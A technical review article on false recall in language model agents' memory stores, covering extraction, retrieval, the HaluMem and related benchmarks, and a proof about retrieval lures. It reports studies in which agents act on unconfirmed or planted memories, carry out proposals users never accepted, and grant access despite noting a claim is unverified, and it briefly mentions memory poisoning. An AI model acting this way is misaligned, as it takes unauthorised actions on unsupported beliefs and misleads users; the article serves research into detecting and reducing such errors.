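# Reducing false recall in language model agents with exact records and symbolic checks

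## What an agent remembers, and what counts as a false memory

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work towards a goal over many steps. At each step, it reads an input, picks an action such as answering a question or calling a calendar tool, and reads the result. Agents that serve the same person for weeks usually keep a memory store, which is data held outside the model's weights for use in later steps or sessions. False recall occurs when such an agent reports a memory that its history does not support, such as a choice nobody made. Two remedies are exact records and symbolic checks. An exact record is an unaltered copy of what someone said or did, with its time and source. A symbolic check is a test that ordinary program logic runs on explicit fields or rules, giving the same result each time.

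A language model keeps nothing new between calls. It works only from its weights and the text in its context window, the limited stretch it can read at once. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the usual agent, which discards what it learned when a task ends, with agents whose behaviour depends on state built up earlier. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives an example of the first kind, a debugging assistant that rereads the same files every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A bigger window only postpones the problem, since the computation needed for attention grows quadratically with length and models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably. Designers therefore store notes outside the context window. The notes that matter here are what the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls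 factual memory, which consists of explicit facts about past events, the user and the outside world.

### Dana's trip

An invented example shows most of what can go wrong. Dana is planning a flight with an assistant's help, and the full history is short.

| Record | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Dana writes, "I'll probably fly to Lisbon on the 14th." |
| 2 | 9 March | Dana writes, "The Lisbon flight is now on the 16th." |
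| 3 | 9 March | The assistant replies, "TAP has a direct flight that morning. Shall I book it?" |
| 4 | 9 March | Dana writes, "Can you find me a hotel near the river?" |
| 5 | 12 March | Dana asks, "Which airline did I choose?" |

She chose none. A good answer would be that the assistant suggested TAP on 9 March and that Dana never took up the suggestion.

### Write, consolidate, retrieve, answer

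Information passes through four steps between record 1 and an answer on 12 March. In the write step, the agent saves either an exact record from the conversation or an extracted memory, which is a fact or summary that a model writes from the original text ("Dana flies to Lisbon on 14 March"). Consolidation merges, rewrites or summarises stored items into a smaller set, and in this example it should detect that record 2 replaces record 1. Retrieval searches the store for items relevant to the current question and copies a few into the context window. The model then answers from the question and those items.

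Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, a benchmark for errors in memory systems, write nearly the same chain as nested functions:

$$\hat{M} = U(E(D)), \qquad \hat{R} = R(\hat{M}, q), \qquad \hat{y} = A(\hat{R}, q)$$

$D$ is the dialogue, $E$ extracts memories from it, $U$ updates the store, $R$ retrieves items for question $q$, and $A$ is the model that produces the answer $\hat{y}$. Because the functions are nested, each receives only the output of the one before. If $E$ turns "probably" into a plain statement, $U$, $R$ and $A$ cannot restore the word unless the original text survives somewhere. A wrong $\hat{y}$ alone does not indicate which function failed.

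Systems carry out these steps in quite different ways. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares several. In Mem0, a language model extracts small, separate facts, then issues commands to add, update or delete entries in the store. In A-MEM, the model writes descriptive notes and links them. StructMem extracts people, things and relations into a graph and retrieves the part surrounding whatever the question mentions. Ding and colleagues list further stages that a long-running agent needs, including validating a note before it takes effect and rolling back a bad one. They found that the 435 works they coded concentrate on accumulating and retrieving state.

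### How an agent searches its store

Most systems retrieve by closeness of meaning, or dense retrieval. A separate model converts each stored text into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does the same to the question and compares the lists by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

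$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

In a toy version with two numbers per text, let Dana's question about the airline be (0.6, 0.8), the TAP suggestion (0.8, 0.6) and the hotel request (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the cosine of two texts is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The suggestion scores 0.96 against the question and the hotel request scores 0.6. The suggestion scores higher although the only word that the question and record 3 share is "I". Its score reflects a common topic and doesn't show whether Dana chose anything.

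Keyword retrieval goes by shared words instead, and its standard scoring formula is BM25. For each word $w$ of the query, a record earns

$$\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L}{\bar{L}}\right)}$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $n$ the number that contain $w$, $f$ the count of $w$ in this record, $L$ the record's length and $\bar{L}$ the average length; $k_1$ and $b$ are settings, often about 1.2 and 0.75. Rare words earn more. With the four records that precede Dana's question, "TAP" (in one record) is worth 1.20 in a record of average length and "Lisbon" (in two) is worth 0.69. Repetition counts, but less each time: a second "TAP" in the same record lifts its score by about 38 per cent instead of doubling it. The weakness is plain from Dana's question, where "airline" and "choose" match nothing in the store.

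Many systems therefore run both searches. Du describes dense retrieval as the default, often supplemented by BM25 and by filters on fields such as the timestamp. A reranker, which is a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate, may then reorder the list. If the question is when Dana flies, the first search might rank records 1 and 2 almost equally, and a reranker that responds to the word "now" in record 2 would move that record to the top.

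### What makes a recall false

An agent's history is everything people said to it and everything it said and did, including anything the store didn't keep. An answer is a false recall if it presents a claim as coming from that history and the history does not support the claim as stated. An answer can therefore match the store word for word and still be a false recall, because the stored note may misreport the conversation.

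In the simplest case, the assistant states something nobody ever said, such as telling Dana that she chose Lufthansa or that she likes window seats. The second example is what *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) calls over-inference, where models fabricate attributes of a user beyond what the evidence supports. The paper tests for it with 150 invented personas, some that fit a stereotype and some that go against it. The assistant can also attach a real fact to the wrong person. Garg and colleagues store a profile of Yuki Tanaka, who cannot eat shellfish, and then ask whether Noah Brooks eats it. The history contains nothing about Noah, so the only correct response is to abstain, meaning to decline to answer because no record supports one.

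A superseded fact, such as "You fly on the 14th," was true when recorded but has since been replaced. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces errors through memory systems, describes a real case in which a user's count of bird species had risen from 27 to 32. The store held both figures, but retrieval returned only the 27. Keeping the old figure was not a mistake. An agent that says "On 3 March you expected to fly on the 14th" recalls record 1 correctly, and it makes an error only if it leaves out the date and the later change.

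The agent would also be wrong to tell Dana that on 3 March she had settled on the 14th, because she said "probably". Compression is the usual reason a guess becomes a certainty like this. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, points out that developers tune memory systems for short notes and fast, accurate retrieval, and these goals favour dropping words that don't carry the answer, such as hedges, attributions and dates. When he put the same hedge in its own labelled field instead of a bracketed aside, it survived tight compression more often (30 against 14 per cent on one model, 56 against 41 on another), though the first model still lost it most of the time.

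Losing a hedge such as "probably" changes what agents do. In *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), an agent decided access requests using a remembered false claim that someone called Alice was an administrator. When the claim was stated flatly, all five models tested granted 81 per cent of requests. When it said she was "probably" an administrator, two models granted none and the others granted between 24 and 40 per cent. The scenarios are small and hand-built by a single author, and the mix of requests fixes the 81 per cent figure, so the gap between the phrasings is more reliable than the exact percentages. The damage is also hard to undo. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), a store that keeps only one conclusion has no information for recovering the alternatives. An agent with the note "API X failed" becomes less likely to try the service again, and so less likely to find out that it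 works. Summaries can also drop conditions. One of the MemFail texts describes a man who draws maps only if he has just finished a negotiation, and a summary that keeps only "draws maps" wrongly implies that he does so habitually.

Dana's own question could lead to the fourth kind of error, crediting a statement to the wrong speaker. The assistant, not Dana, produced the words "TAP" and "book it" in the history. Psychologists separate item memory (did I come across this?) from source memory (where, when and how?), a distinction that *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) applies to people who misremember whether they or an AI system wrote a text. An agent that answers "You chose TAP" remembers the item but gets its source wrong. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 160 scenarios around this situation, with matched histories in which the user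 either accepts an assistant's proposal or ignores it. One agent, built on the model Qwen3.8-Flash with Mem0 as its memory, carried out 26 per cent of the ignored proposals. That rose to 53 per cent when the researchers also showed the agent the text of the proposals, without marking whether the user had accepted them. The test scores actions rather than answers to "what did I choose?", so the agent may sometimes have acted without believing that the user had agreed. Still, the result is a clear warning that more complete notes can make this error worse when they leave out who accepted what.

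An omission is not a false recall. If the assistant replies that it can find no record of Dana's travel date, it has failed her, because record 2 exists, but it has said nothing false about the past. By contrast, "You never told me a date" would be false. Usage varies, and in HaluMem, Chen and colleagues count omissions as memory hallucinations. It helps to count the two separately because an agent that always abstains has no false recalls but is useless, and a single error rate would hide the tradeoff between false recalls and omissions. Omissions can also cause false recalls, as in the bird case, where retrieval missed the newer record and the agent answered with the older one.

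### Errors that look like false recall

An answer is a false recall if it misreports the user's history, whatever caused the error. Suppose Dana asks which airlines fly direct to Lisbon, and the model names one that dropped the route last year. That error comes from the model's training, but it is not a false recall because the answer makes no claim about Dana's history. If the model wrongly says "You chose TAP" because its training text often mentions TAP and Lisbon together, the error also comes from training, but it is a false recall because the answer claims to report that history. Researchers on hallucination make a related distinction between factual errors, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text the model received. False recall is close to a faithfulness error, except that the answer is compared with the whole history rather than the text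 in the context window.

Conversely, an agent can faithfully recall a stored statement that is untrue. Dana may have mistyped the date, or the airline may have moved the flight to the 17th without telling anyone. "On 9 March you told me it was the 16th" is then correct recall of a wrong date, and no exact record can protect against that, or against a lie that an attacker plants in the store (memory poisoning). Kwon built sessions in which someone remarked, truthfully at the time, that Alice had become an administrator, and the agent never saw the later revocation. Two memory products kept the promotion as a plain fact in all four sessions, although the history supported only "someone said so at the time" and didn't justify treating the role as current and certain.

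Agents can also mislead themselves. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied agents that write reflections on their failed attempts and consult them on the next try. On simulated household tasks and programming problems, the agents stored confident but wrong readings of the task and kept acting on them, even though each new trial presented the correct task again. The agents retrieved each reflection exactly as written, but they had stored a guess about why an attempt failed as if it were a finding, which is the same kind of error as dropping "probably" from a stored claim.

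### Two published taxonomies

In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya sort wrong answers into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. In an omission, the model signals that retrieval failed. A confabulation is a wrong answer given even though the right one was already in the loaded context. In the ordinary senses of the words, a commission would be an unsupported assertion and a distortion would be a real item that has been altered. Three annotators labelled all 500 questions of LongMemEval, a test of long-term chat memory, and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). So far the scheme has been applied to only one fairly weak system, which used a single 32-billion-parameter model and got 24.9 per cent of the questions right.

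In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) class memorization hallucinations alongside errors of reasoning, execution, perception and communication. They divide memorization hallucinations into two types, according to which memory operation goes wrong. In a retrieval hallucination, the agent fetches irrelevant or non-existent information. In their example, an agent has a project meeting today at 10:00 and a customer meeting tomorrow at 13:00, but reports both as tomorrow's. In an update hallucination, the agent wrongly modifies or deletes stored information. In their example of this type, a user cancels tomorrow morning's meetings and the agent clears the afternoon too.

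Applied to Dana, the two schemes part company quickly.

| What happens | False recall? | Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records 1 and 2 are both in context; the answer is "the 14th" | Yes, superseded fact | Confabulation | Retrieval, going by the meetings example |
| Search misses record 2; the answer is "the 14th" | Yes, superseded fact | Commission or distortion | Retrieval |
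| Consolidation deletes both dates; the answer is "I find no date" | No, omission | Omission | Update |
| The write step stores "Dana chose TAP"; the answer is "TAP" | Yes, wrong speaker | Commission or distortion | No clear place |

The top row matters most in practice. In the meetings example, both entries were in the store with their dates, and if both reached the model intact, the search worked and the model misread the result. An engineer following Lin and colleagues' label would check the search code, whereas one following Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, who argue that better retrieval cannot fix this kind of error, would check the answering model. The bottom row shows a gap in Lin and colleagues' labels. They list inaccurate writing among the causes of memory errors, but a false note added at the outset is neither a bad fetch nor a bad edit.

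Three papers use "confabulation" in different senses, so a rate from one cannot be compared with a rate from another. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya use it only for errors made when the right answer was available. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which concerns what models learned in training, uses it for errors that persist whatever the prompt or sampling settings, and attributes them to absent or inaccessible knowledge. It calls errors made while the knowledge is present "semantic illusion". Dixit and colleagues use "memory confabulation" for the mistaken reflections described above.

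## Where false memories enter, measured step by step

If Dana's assistant answers "TAP", that alone does not show which step went wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore built HaluMem to check the store as well as the answer. After each conversation, they compare what a memory system has stored with a list of what it should have stored, and they score extraction, updating and answering separately. They do not score retrieval separately because they think it rarely adds false content. When the store is correct but the answer is wrong, the scores therefore cannot distinguish a poor search from a misreading.

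### How HaluMem works

The test follows 20 invented users. Each has a profile covering work, health, relationships and tastes, and a scripted life in which these change over 10 to 20 years. Language models turned the scripts into conversations and wrote memory points, which are short statements that a good system should have stored afterwards. The test contains 14,948 memory points, 3,122 updates and 3,467 questions. Eight people checked 700 sessions, about half of the test's smaller version, and judged 95.7 per cent of the items correct.

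HaluMem comes in two sizes. The Medium set has about 160,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per user. The Long set has about a million, because Chen and colleagues added general-knowledge questions and maths problems unrelated to the user. Both sets have the same memory points and test questions, so a drop in score on the Long set shows how much the irrelevant material hurts a system.

The conversations also contain 2,648 planted items. In each, the assistant brings up a false but plausible detail about the user, and the user doesn't confirm it. Record 3 in Dana's history is similar: the assistant mentions TAP, and Dana moves on to hotels. False memory resistance is the share of planted items that a system leaves out of its store, while recall is the share of real memory points that it captures:

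$$\text{FMR} = \frac{N_{\text{miss}}}{N_D}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{should}}}$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of planted items and $N_{\text{miss}}$ is the number of those the system ignored. $N_{\text{should}}$ is the number of real points and $N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number of those the system extracted correctly. A system that stores 3 of 10 planted items has a resistance of 70 per cent. A system that stores nothing has a resistance of 100 per cent, so resistance means little without recall.

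### Systems that store more also store more falsehoods

The table gives percentages for the Medium set, then the Long set.

| System | Real points recovered | Planted items ignored | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.91 → 3.23 | 56.80 → 87.65 | 19.17 → 17.29 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.28 → 2.24 | 55.70 → 88.36 | 19.28 → 21.82 |
| Memobase | 14.55 → 6.18 | 80.78 → 85.39 | 29.97 → 29.46 |
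| Supermemory | 41.53 → 53.02 | 51.77 → 36.86 | 22.24 → 22.21 |
| MemOS | 74.07 → 81.90 | 44.94 → 28.85 | 15.17 → 16.61 |
| Zep | no score | no score | 21.92 → 22.51 |

Zep has no extraction scores because its interface cannot list everything it stored from one session. For each of the other five systems, recall and resistance move in opposite directions between the Medium and Long sets. Mem0's resistance is much higher on the Long set, but only because it stored far fewer memories, 2,433 compared with 16,291 on the Medium set. MemOS stored more on the Long set, 99,462 memories compared with 71,793, and took in more of both the real and the planted items.

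Subtracting a system's resistance score from 100 gives the share of planted items it accepted. On the Medium set, Mem0 accepted 43.2 per cent of the planted items and recovered 42.9 per cent of the real ones, so it barely distinguished what the user had said from what the assistant had mentioned. On the Long set, the figures were 12.4 and 3.2 per cent. MemOS is the only system that recovered real items at a higher rate than it accepted planted ones (74 against 55 per cent on Medium, 82 against 71 on Long). These comparisons are rough, since the two scores may treat partial matches differently, but they suggest that most of these systems resist false memories mainly by storing less.

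Wrong answers ranged from about 15 to 30 per cent. When Mem0's store nearly emptied, its rate of wrong answers hardly changed, but its omissions rose from 27.81 to 54.60 per cent. It still answered 28.11 per cent of the Long questions correctly with almost nothing stored. This is probably partly because 828 of the questions, or 24 per cent, ask about things the user never said, for which "I don't know" is the right answer. False notes can't explain all of its remaining wrong answers. Another 769 questions contain a false premise, which a model may accept if it has nothing to check it against.

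No system made a wrong update in more than 2 per cent of cases, but this low error rate leaves out missed updates. Mem0 missed 74 per cent of the updates on the Medium set and 98.5 per cent on the Long set, and even MemOS missed more than a third on both. Chen and colleagues attribute the missed updates mostly to extraction. A system that never stored Dana's first date has no old entry to correct when she changes it. The researchers conclude that errors in extraction build up and carry through to the answers. Systems that store more of the real points tend to answer better, but the six systems also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in answers is due to extraction.

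GPT-4o wrote the answers and also judged them, along with the updates and the extracted memories. The human checkers reviewed the test data but not these verdicts. When judging memory accuracy, GPT-4o was told to take particular care with negation, quantities, time and subjects, but not certainty. A note that Dana "flies on the 14th" might pass even though she had said "probably". The judge also accepts memories supported by the dialogue, which includes the assistant's own remarks, so false memory resistance is the main score for catching errors about who said what.

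The ranking also needs an outside check. Six of the nine people who wrote the HaluMem paper work at the company MemTensor, and seven of the nine names also appear on the paper that introduced MemOS, the top-ranked system. The HaluMem paper does report MemOS's resistance score, the lowest of the five systems on both sets, and the data and code are public so that others can rerun the test.

### How a remark becomes a fact

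Kwon's access-control experiments in *Manufactured Confidence* detect the loss of certainty that HaluMem may miss, and they narrow down where it happens. He gave a casual remark about Alice's promotion to Mem0 and to LangMem, LangChain's memory library. With all five phrasings he tried, both rewrote the remark as a confident, dated statement that Alice was an administrator. A control that stored each turn verbatim never did. Changing Mem0's extraction model barely helped, as each of the four he tried removed the hedge in at least four cases out of five.

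Sentences lost their hedges when a language model rewrote them, not when they were converted to embeddings. Kwon found that a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish hedged from unhedged statements using only their embeddings. Dense retrieval doesn't make up for this loss, because a hedge changes an embedding only slightly and has little effect on which items the search returns.

Zep was a partial exception. It keeps a graph of dated facts and reconciles new statements with old ones. In tests on twelve invented people, it never restated "probably an admin" as fact. But it dropped the attribution from a claim every time, and it restated "rumor has it" claims as fact for eleven of the twelve. A system that does this might preserve Dana's "probably" in record 1 but lose the fact that the assistant, not Dana, brought up TAP.

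Keeping the attribution would not have been enough in Kwon's tests. When he added "a user states" to the false claim about Alice, four of the five models still granted 79 to 81 per cent of requests, almost exactly as they did for the bare claim. Only Claude Haiku became noticeably more cautious, granting 47 per cent. A forged reference to a "system of record" made no difference to any of them. Not every hedge worked either, as "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. In the reasons Kwon read for acting on "reportedly", GPT-4o mini and a Llama model passed over the word in all 19 of the grants he examined for each. Claude Sonnet pointed out in 18 of 19 that the claim was unverified but granted access anyway, so its problem was a low bar for acting rather than a failure to notice.

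False claims could also make the models too strict. Kwon reversed the test by making Alice a real administrator and storing a flat claim that she could only view files. All three models he tried then refused requests they should have allowed.

The updating step worked when Alice lost her role within the same session. Both products recorded the change, and the agent made no wrong grants in 16 requests. When the agent never saw the change, it wrongly granted 69 per cent of requests with Mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem. Dana's case falls between these two, because her assistant saw the new date, but six days after the old one.

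Kwon's most useful fix was to instruct the extracting model to keep the speaker's degree of certainty. This cut wrong grants on hedged claims from 45 to 10 per cent, and the agent still acted on statements that were confident to begin with. However, it also doubled the share of hedged cases passed to a human, from 35 to 70 per cent. Adding an "unverified" tag to the confident claim after the rewriting worked less well, and agents using Mem0 still wrongly granted between 28 and 52 per cent of requests. An instruction to distrust the memory made the agents refer every decision to a human, even when the memory was correct. Giving the agents a second source worked best, and all three models tested made every decision correctly when they could consult an official directory. But Kwon's directory was always right, and a real one can be out of date.

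### Wrong lessons from failed attempts

False notes can also arise when an agent guesses why a tool call failed. Suppose Dana's assistant later tries to book her flight and the booking tool returns only "failed". The assistant might write that the flight is full when her card has actually expired, and then rely on that note the next time. Dixit and colleagues measured this kind of error in agents built on Reflexion, a method for writing and reusing such notes.

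They used existing logs in which GPT-3.5-turbo attempted 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with up to 15 trials per task. To find agents that were stuck on one explanation, they defined a reflection repetition rate:

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\left|\{r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists\, j < i,\ \text{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85\}\right|}{|M| - 1}$$

$M$ is the set of reflections $r_0, r_1, \ldots$ on one task, and $\text{sim}$ measures how closely two texts match as strings of characters. The rate is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If three of five reflections are near-copies, the rate is 3/4, or 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a task's memory frozen when the rate is 0.5 or higher. Of the 50 tasks that needed any reflection, 16 had frozen memories, and none of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed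 to handle. One task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, and all 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave.

Tasks with frozen memory took an average of 7.6 trials, against 1.5 for the others, and repetition correlated strongly with the number of trials needed (0.81). Task difficulty could explain this even if the notes did no harm, because harder tasks produce more reflections, and each new reflection has more earlier ones to match. Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 tasks and erased the memory before every trial. The agent solved two of them on the first trial, though they had taken seven and eight trials with the notes. It failed to solve the other 14 within the ten trials allowed. So the false notes clearly hurt the agent in two tasks, but it probably couldn't have solved most of the others anyway.

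As a remedy, a small program took over the diagnosis from the model. It searched each log for actions that had produced the response "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent kept repeating, then added these to the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from zero to 86 per cent (134 of 156), and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also restated the task, which may account for much of the improvement in naming the object. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than it had without memory. The paper gives the original agent's total as zero, but the same table lists trial counts for its solutions, so the run without memory is the safer comparison.

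GPT-4o mini, a newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without a parser, but it still solved only two tasks. The result of zero in 121 therefore applies more to a model several generations old than to current agents. Even in current agents, though, an accurate note about a failure may not give the agent the ability to fix it.

The remedy did little on programming problems. Dixit and colleagues applied a version of it to four problems with frozen memory. The agent solved two of the four before the change and two after, but not the same two. Average repetition fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems immediately and wrote no reflections on them. Repetition rose on the other two.

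Dixit and colleagues blame vague feedback for these errors. Memory froze in 32 per cent of the household tasks and 82 per cent of tasks in a simulated web shop, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. It froze in 17 per cent of programming tasks, where a failed test identifies the exact check that went wrong. These kinds of task differ in more than their feedback, but the explanation is plausible because an agent told only that it failed has to guess why.

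### Wrong rules from correct examples

An agent can also go wrong when everything in its store is true. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed a small Llama model six correctly labelled film reviews. Every positive review was marked with "[!]". They then put the mark on negative reviews, which the model would call positive if it had learned to rely on the mark rather than the text. They also removed the mark from positive reviews, and repeated the whole test with the negative examples marked instead.

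The same thing happened with school maths problems. In one case, stored examples containing the word "younger" called for addition, and the model then added when a new problem with that word called for subtraction. Giving it more examples made such errors more common. More examples also strengthened useful patterns, making the model more likely to use the software commands in its examples instead of those it knew from training.

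Tran and colleagues call this "false memory". The model misapplies its examples without misreporting them, so the error is not itself false recall, but it can lead to it. If Dana had taken six morning flights because nothing else was on sale, an agent might infer that she prefers them and then tell her, "You said you like flying early."

To detect such rules before the model answers, Tran and colleagues look at its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading. They leave out one of the $N$ stored examples at a time and show the model the rest. Then they compare its state after a changed question $q'$ with its state after the question from the example they left out. If $s'_i$ and $s_i$ are these two states when example $i$ is missing, the average movement is

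$$\text{movement}(q') = \frac{(s'_1 - s_1) + \dots + (s'_N - s_N)}{N}$$

A large movement in the state can be correct. If a marked review is now negative, the state should move towards "negative", and failing to move is an error. If the mark has only been removed from a positive review, the state should stay where it was. The method therefore checks the direction of the movement when the state should move, and whether the movement leaves the usual range when it should stay.

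In the controlled tests, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.97 on AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct case (0.5 is guessing). On established benchmarks for maths, code and reasoning, it scored between 0.72 and 0.86. The model's own confidence was a much weaker signal in most of these tests. The method needs access to hidden states, which companies that sell models through an interface usually don't provide. Someone also has to suspect a misleading feature before they can write a question that tests for it. The experiments put the examples straight into the prompt of a model with about three billion parameters, so they don't show how often a working agent picks up such rules.

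### When the best system is wrong, it rarely says so

HaluMem links bad storage to bad answers only by comparing whole systems. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, followed individual facts. A program wrote a script of each invented user's life, with dates for when every fact was true, and a language model then turned it into chats and emails. The questions came from the same script, so Spencer could check whether a system had stored a particular fact properly and then whether it answered the matching question.

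Across 1,092 such pairs, the systems got 24.2 per cent of questions wrong when the stored fact was distorted or missing, and 1.6 per cent when it was sound. The stored fact was distorted or missing in 79 per cent of the wrong answers. These figures don't prove that bad storage caused the errors, because some facts may be hard both to store and to use, and the same model judged the notes and the answers. In one of Spencer's cases, an update destroyed a true memory. The system had filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and when the user later caught a cold, it replaced the allergy with the cold.

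Spencer's longer test covered six users over nine weeks, with questions at three points and 972 answers from each system. The most accurate memory system combined a graph that recorded where each fact came from, a summary that a language model kept up to date, and a fresh search for each question. The main judge, a Claude model, marked 86.4 per cent of its answers correct. Of its 132 errors, 124 (93.9 per cent) were specific wrong answers and eight were abstentions. A plain vector store made 263 errors, of which 165 (62.7 per cent) were specific wrong answers and 98 were abstentions.

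The better system gave a specific wrong answer to 12.8 per cent of all questions, against 17.0 per cent for the vector store. However, a user would have had almost no warning of the better system's errors. Spencer separated wrong answers from abstentions by searching for phrases such as "don't know", and nobody has yet checked that method against human readers.

Spencer also had a second model, DeepSeek v3.2, judge every answer. It was stricter, and the share of the best system's errors that were confident fell to 85.4 per cent, still well above the vector store's 62.5. But the best system no longer made fewer confident errors in total, as all four memory systems gave specific wrong answers to between 22 and 24 per cent of questions. The top ranking also depends on the judge and on what counts as a memory system. A model that read the whole transcript scored 85.7 per cent with the main judge,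 almost level with the best system, and beat it by 79.7 to 72.4 with DeepSeek. Spencer has released the winning design as a software library, so he has a stake in how it ranks, but the high share of confident errors reflects badly on the design and held up under both judges.

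## Why search by meaning can accept something that was never stored

Even when every note in the store is accurate, dense retrieval can score a false statement about Dana's trip as highly as the true records of it. An item like this, which was never stored but resembles stored items, is called a lure. *The Price of Meaning* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large class of memory systems cannot avoid accepting lures. The proof is short and sound, but its conditions are strict, and the paper's own measurements suggest that many real lures don't meet them.

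### Five assumptions

The argument rests on five assumptions, which the paper calls axioms.

1. The system scores each item by the inner product of a query vector and the item's vector (the sum of the products of their matching numbers), or by some increasing function of it. Cosine similarity fits, since it is the inner product of two vectors scaled to length 1.
2. Only an item's meaning affects whether it is relevant.
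3. The embedding model is the best possible one for its limited capacity.
4. Around any item, the share of other items within a small distance $r$ grows roughly in proportion to $r^d$, where $d$ is the number of directions in which nearby items really vary.
5. The lure lies close to a weighted average of stored items.

The second assumption leaves out much of what matters to Dana. Whether record 3 shows that she chose TAP depends on who wrote it, and a system that filters by speaker or date uses information that would be useless if the assumption held.

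Ray Barman and colleagues use the first four assumptions to argue that a growing store eventually loses its old items. New items keep landing near an old one and compete with it for the same searches. If a share $\mu$ of new items lands close enough to compete, and $\Lambda$ is the number of arrivals the system should expect, the chance that the old item still has no competitor is

$$R = e^{-\mu\Lambda}$$

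If one new item in 1,000 competes, this chance is 37 per cent after 1,000 arrivals and 0.7 per cent after 5,000. The formula can overstate losses because it counts an item as lost as soon as one competitor arrives, even though the old item may still score higher. In Dana's case, the search could miss record 2, leading the assistant to answer with the superseded date.

The speed of this loss depends heavily on the set-up. In the earlier paper *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) gave the embedding model BGE-large 40,000 distracting sentences from the same Wikipedia articles as the targets. With its full 1,024 numbers per text, the model still found the right item 99.8 per cent of the time. In *The Price of Meaning*, the same model's accuracy with 10,000 distractors followed a curve that falls by nearly 80 per cent between the first day and the thirtieth.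 The later test added more noise to the queries (0.5 on the papers' scale, against 0.15), and the researchers tuned its decay setting to reproduce a result from the earlier paper. The theorem shows that some forgetting must occur under its assumptions, but it gives no useful estimate for a particular store.

The result about lures needs only assumptions 1 and 5. It therefore applies to a store of any size, even one with four records.

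### The proof

Let $w$ be the query vector, $x_1, \dots, x_k$ the stored items and $f(x) = w \cdot x$ the score of an item. The system accepts anything that scores at least $\tau$, and every stored item clears this threshold by at least a margin $m$. The lure $c$ is a weighted average of the stored items plus an error $e$ no longer than $\delta$:

$$c = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_kx_k + e, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad a_1 + \dots + a_k = 1, \quad \lVert e \rVert \le \delta$$

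Because the score of a sum is the sum of the scores,

$$f(c) = a_1f(x_1) + \dots + a_kf(x_k) + w \cdot e \;\ge\; (\tau + m) - \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert \;\ge\; \tau + m - \delta$$

If every score is at least $\tau + m$, so is their weighted average. The error can lower the total by at most the product of the two lengths, so the lure also passes if $\delta$ is smaller than $m$.

The last step holds only if the query vector has length at most 1, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. With a query vector of length 2, the error could lower the score by up to $2\delta$. Cosine search always meets the condition because it scales every vector to length 1, but a search that uses raw inner products may not. The proof also uses the inner product itself, so a system that passes its scores through an increasing function must measure $m$ before applying the function.

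In Dana's toy example, the vector for the hotel request was (1, 0) and the vector for the TAP suggestion was (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the assistant checks the false claim "Dana asked for a TAP flight with a hotel", which the embedding model places midway between the two records, at (0.949, 0.316). The assistant searches for the claim itself, so the query and the lure are the same vector, and it uses a threshold of 0.85.

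| Item | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel request (stored) | 0.949 × 1 + 0.316 × 0 | 0.949 |
| TAP suggestion (stored) | 0.949 × 0.8 + 0.316 × 0.6 | 0.949 |
| False claim (not stored) | 0.949 × 0.949 + 0.316 × 0.316 | 1.0 |

Both records score 0.099 above the 0.85 threshold, so $m = 0.099$. Their average is (0.9, 0.3), and the claim is 0.051 away from it, so $\delta = 0.051$. By the theorem, the claim must score at least 0.85 + 0.099 − 0.051 = 0.898. Its actual score is 1.0, which is higher than the score of either true record it resembles.

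### Why raising the threshold may still work

Ray Barman and colleagues conclude that tuning the threshold cannot remove this kind of false recall. That is true of the example, but the proof does not establish it in general, because $m$ shrinks as $\tau$ rises. If $s$ is the lowest score among the stored items, the theorem guarantees only that the lure scores at least $s - \delta$. A threshold between $s - \delta$ and $s$ admits every stored item and might reject the lure. In Dana's case, the theorem does not determine whether a threshold between about 0.897 and 0.949 would reject the lure.

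The paper covers this gap with a special case where $\delta$ is zero. The lure is then exactly a weighted average of the stored items, and no threshold that accepts all of them can reject it. But this hardly ever happens in cosine search, where all vectors have length 1. An average of different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1, so the lure can equal a weighted average only if it is a copy of a stored item.

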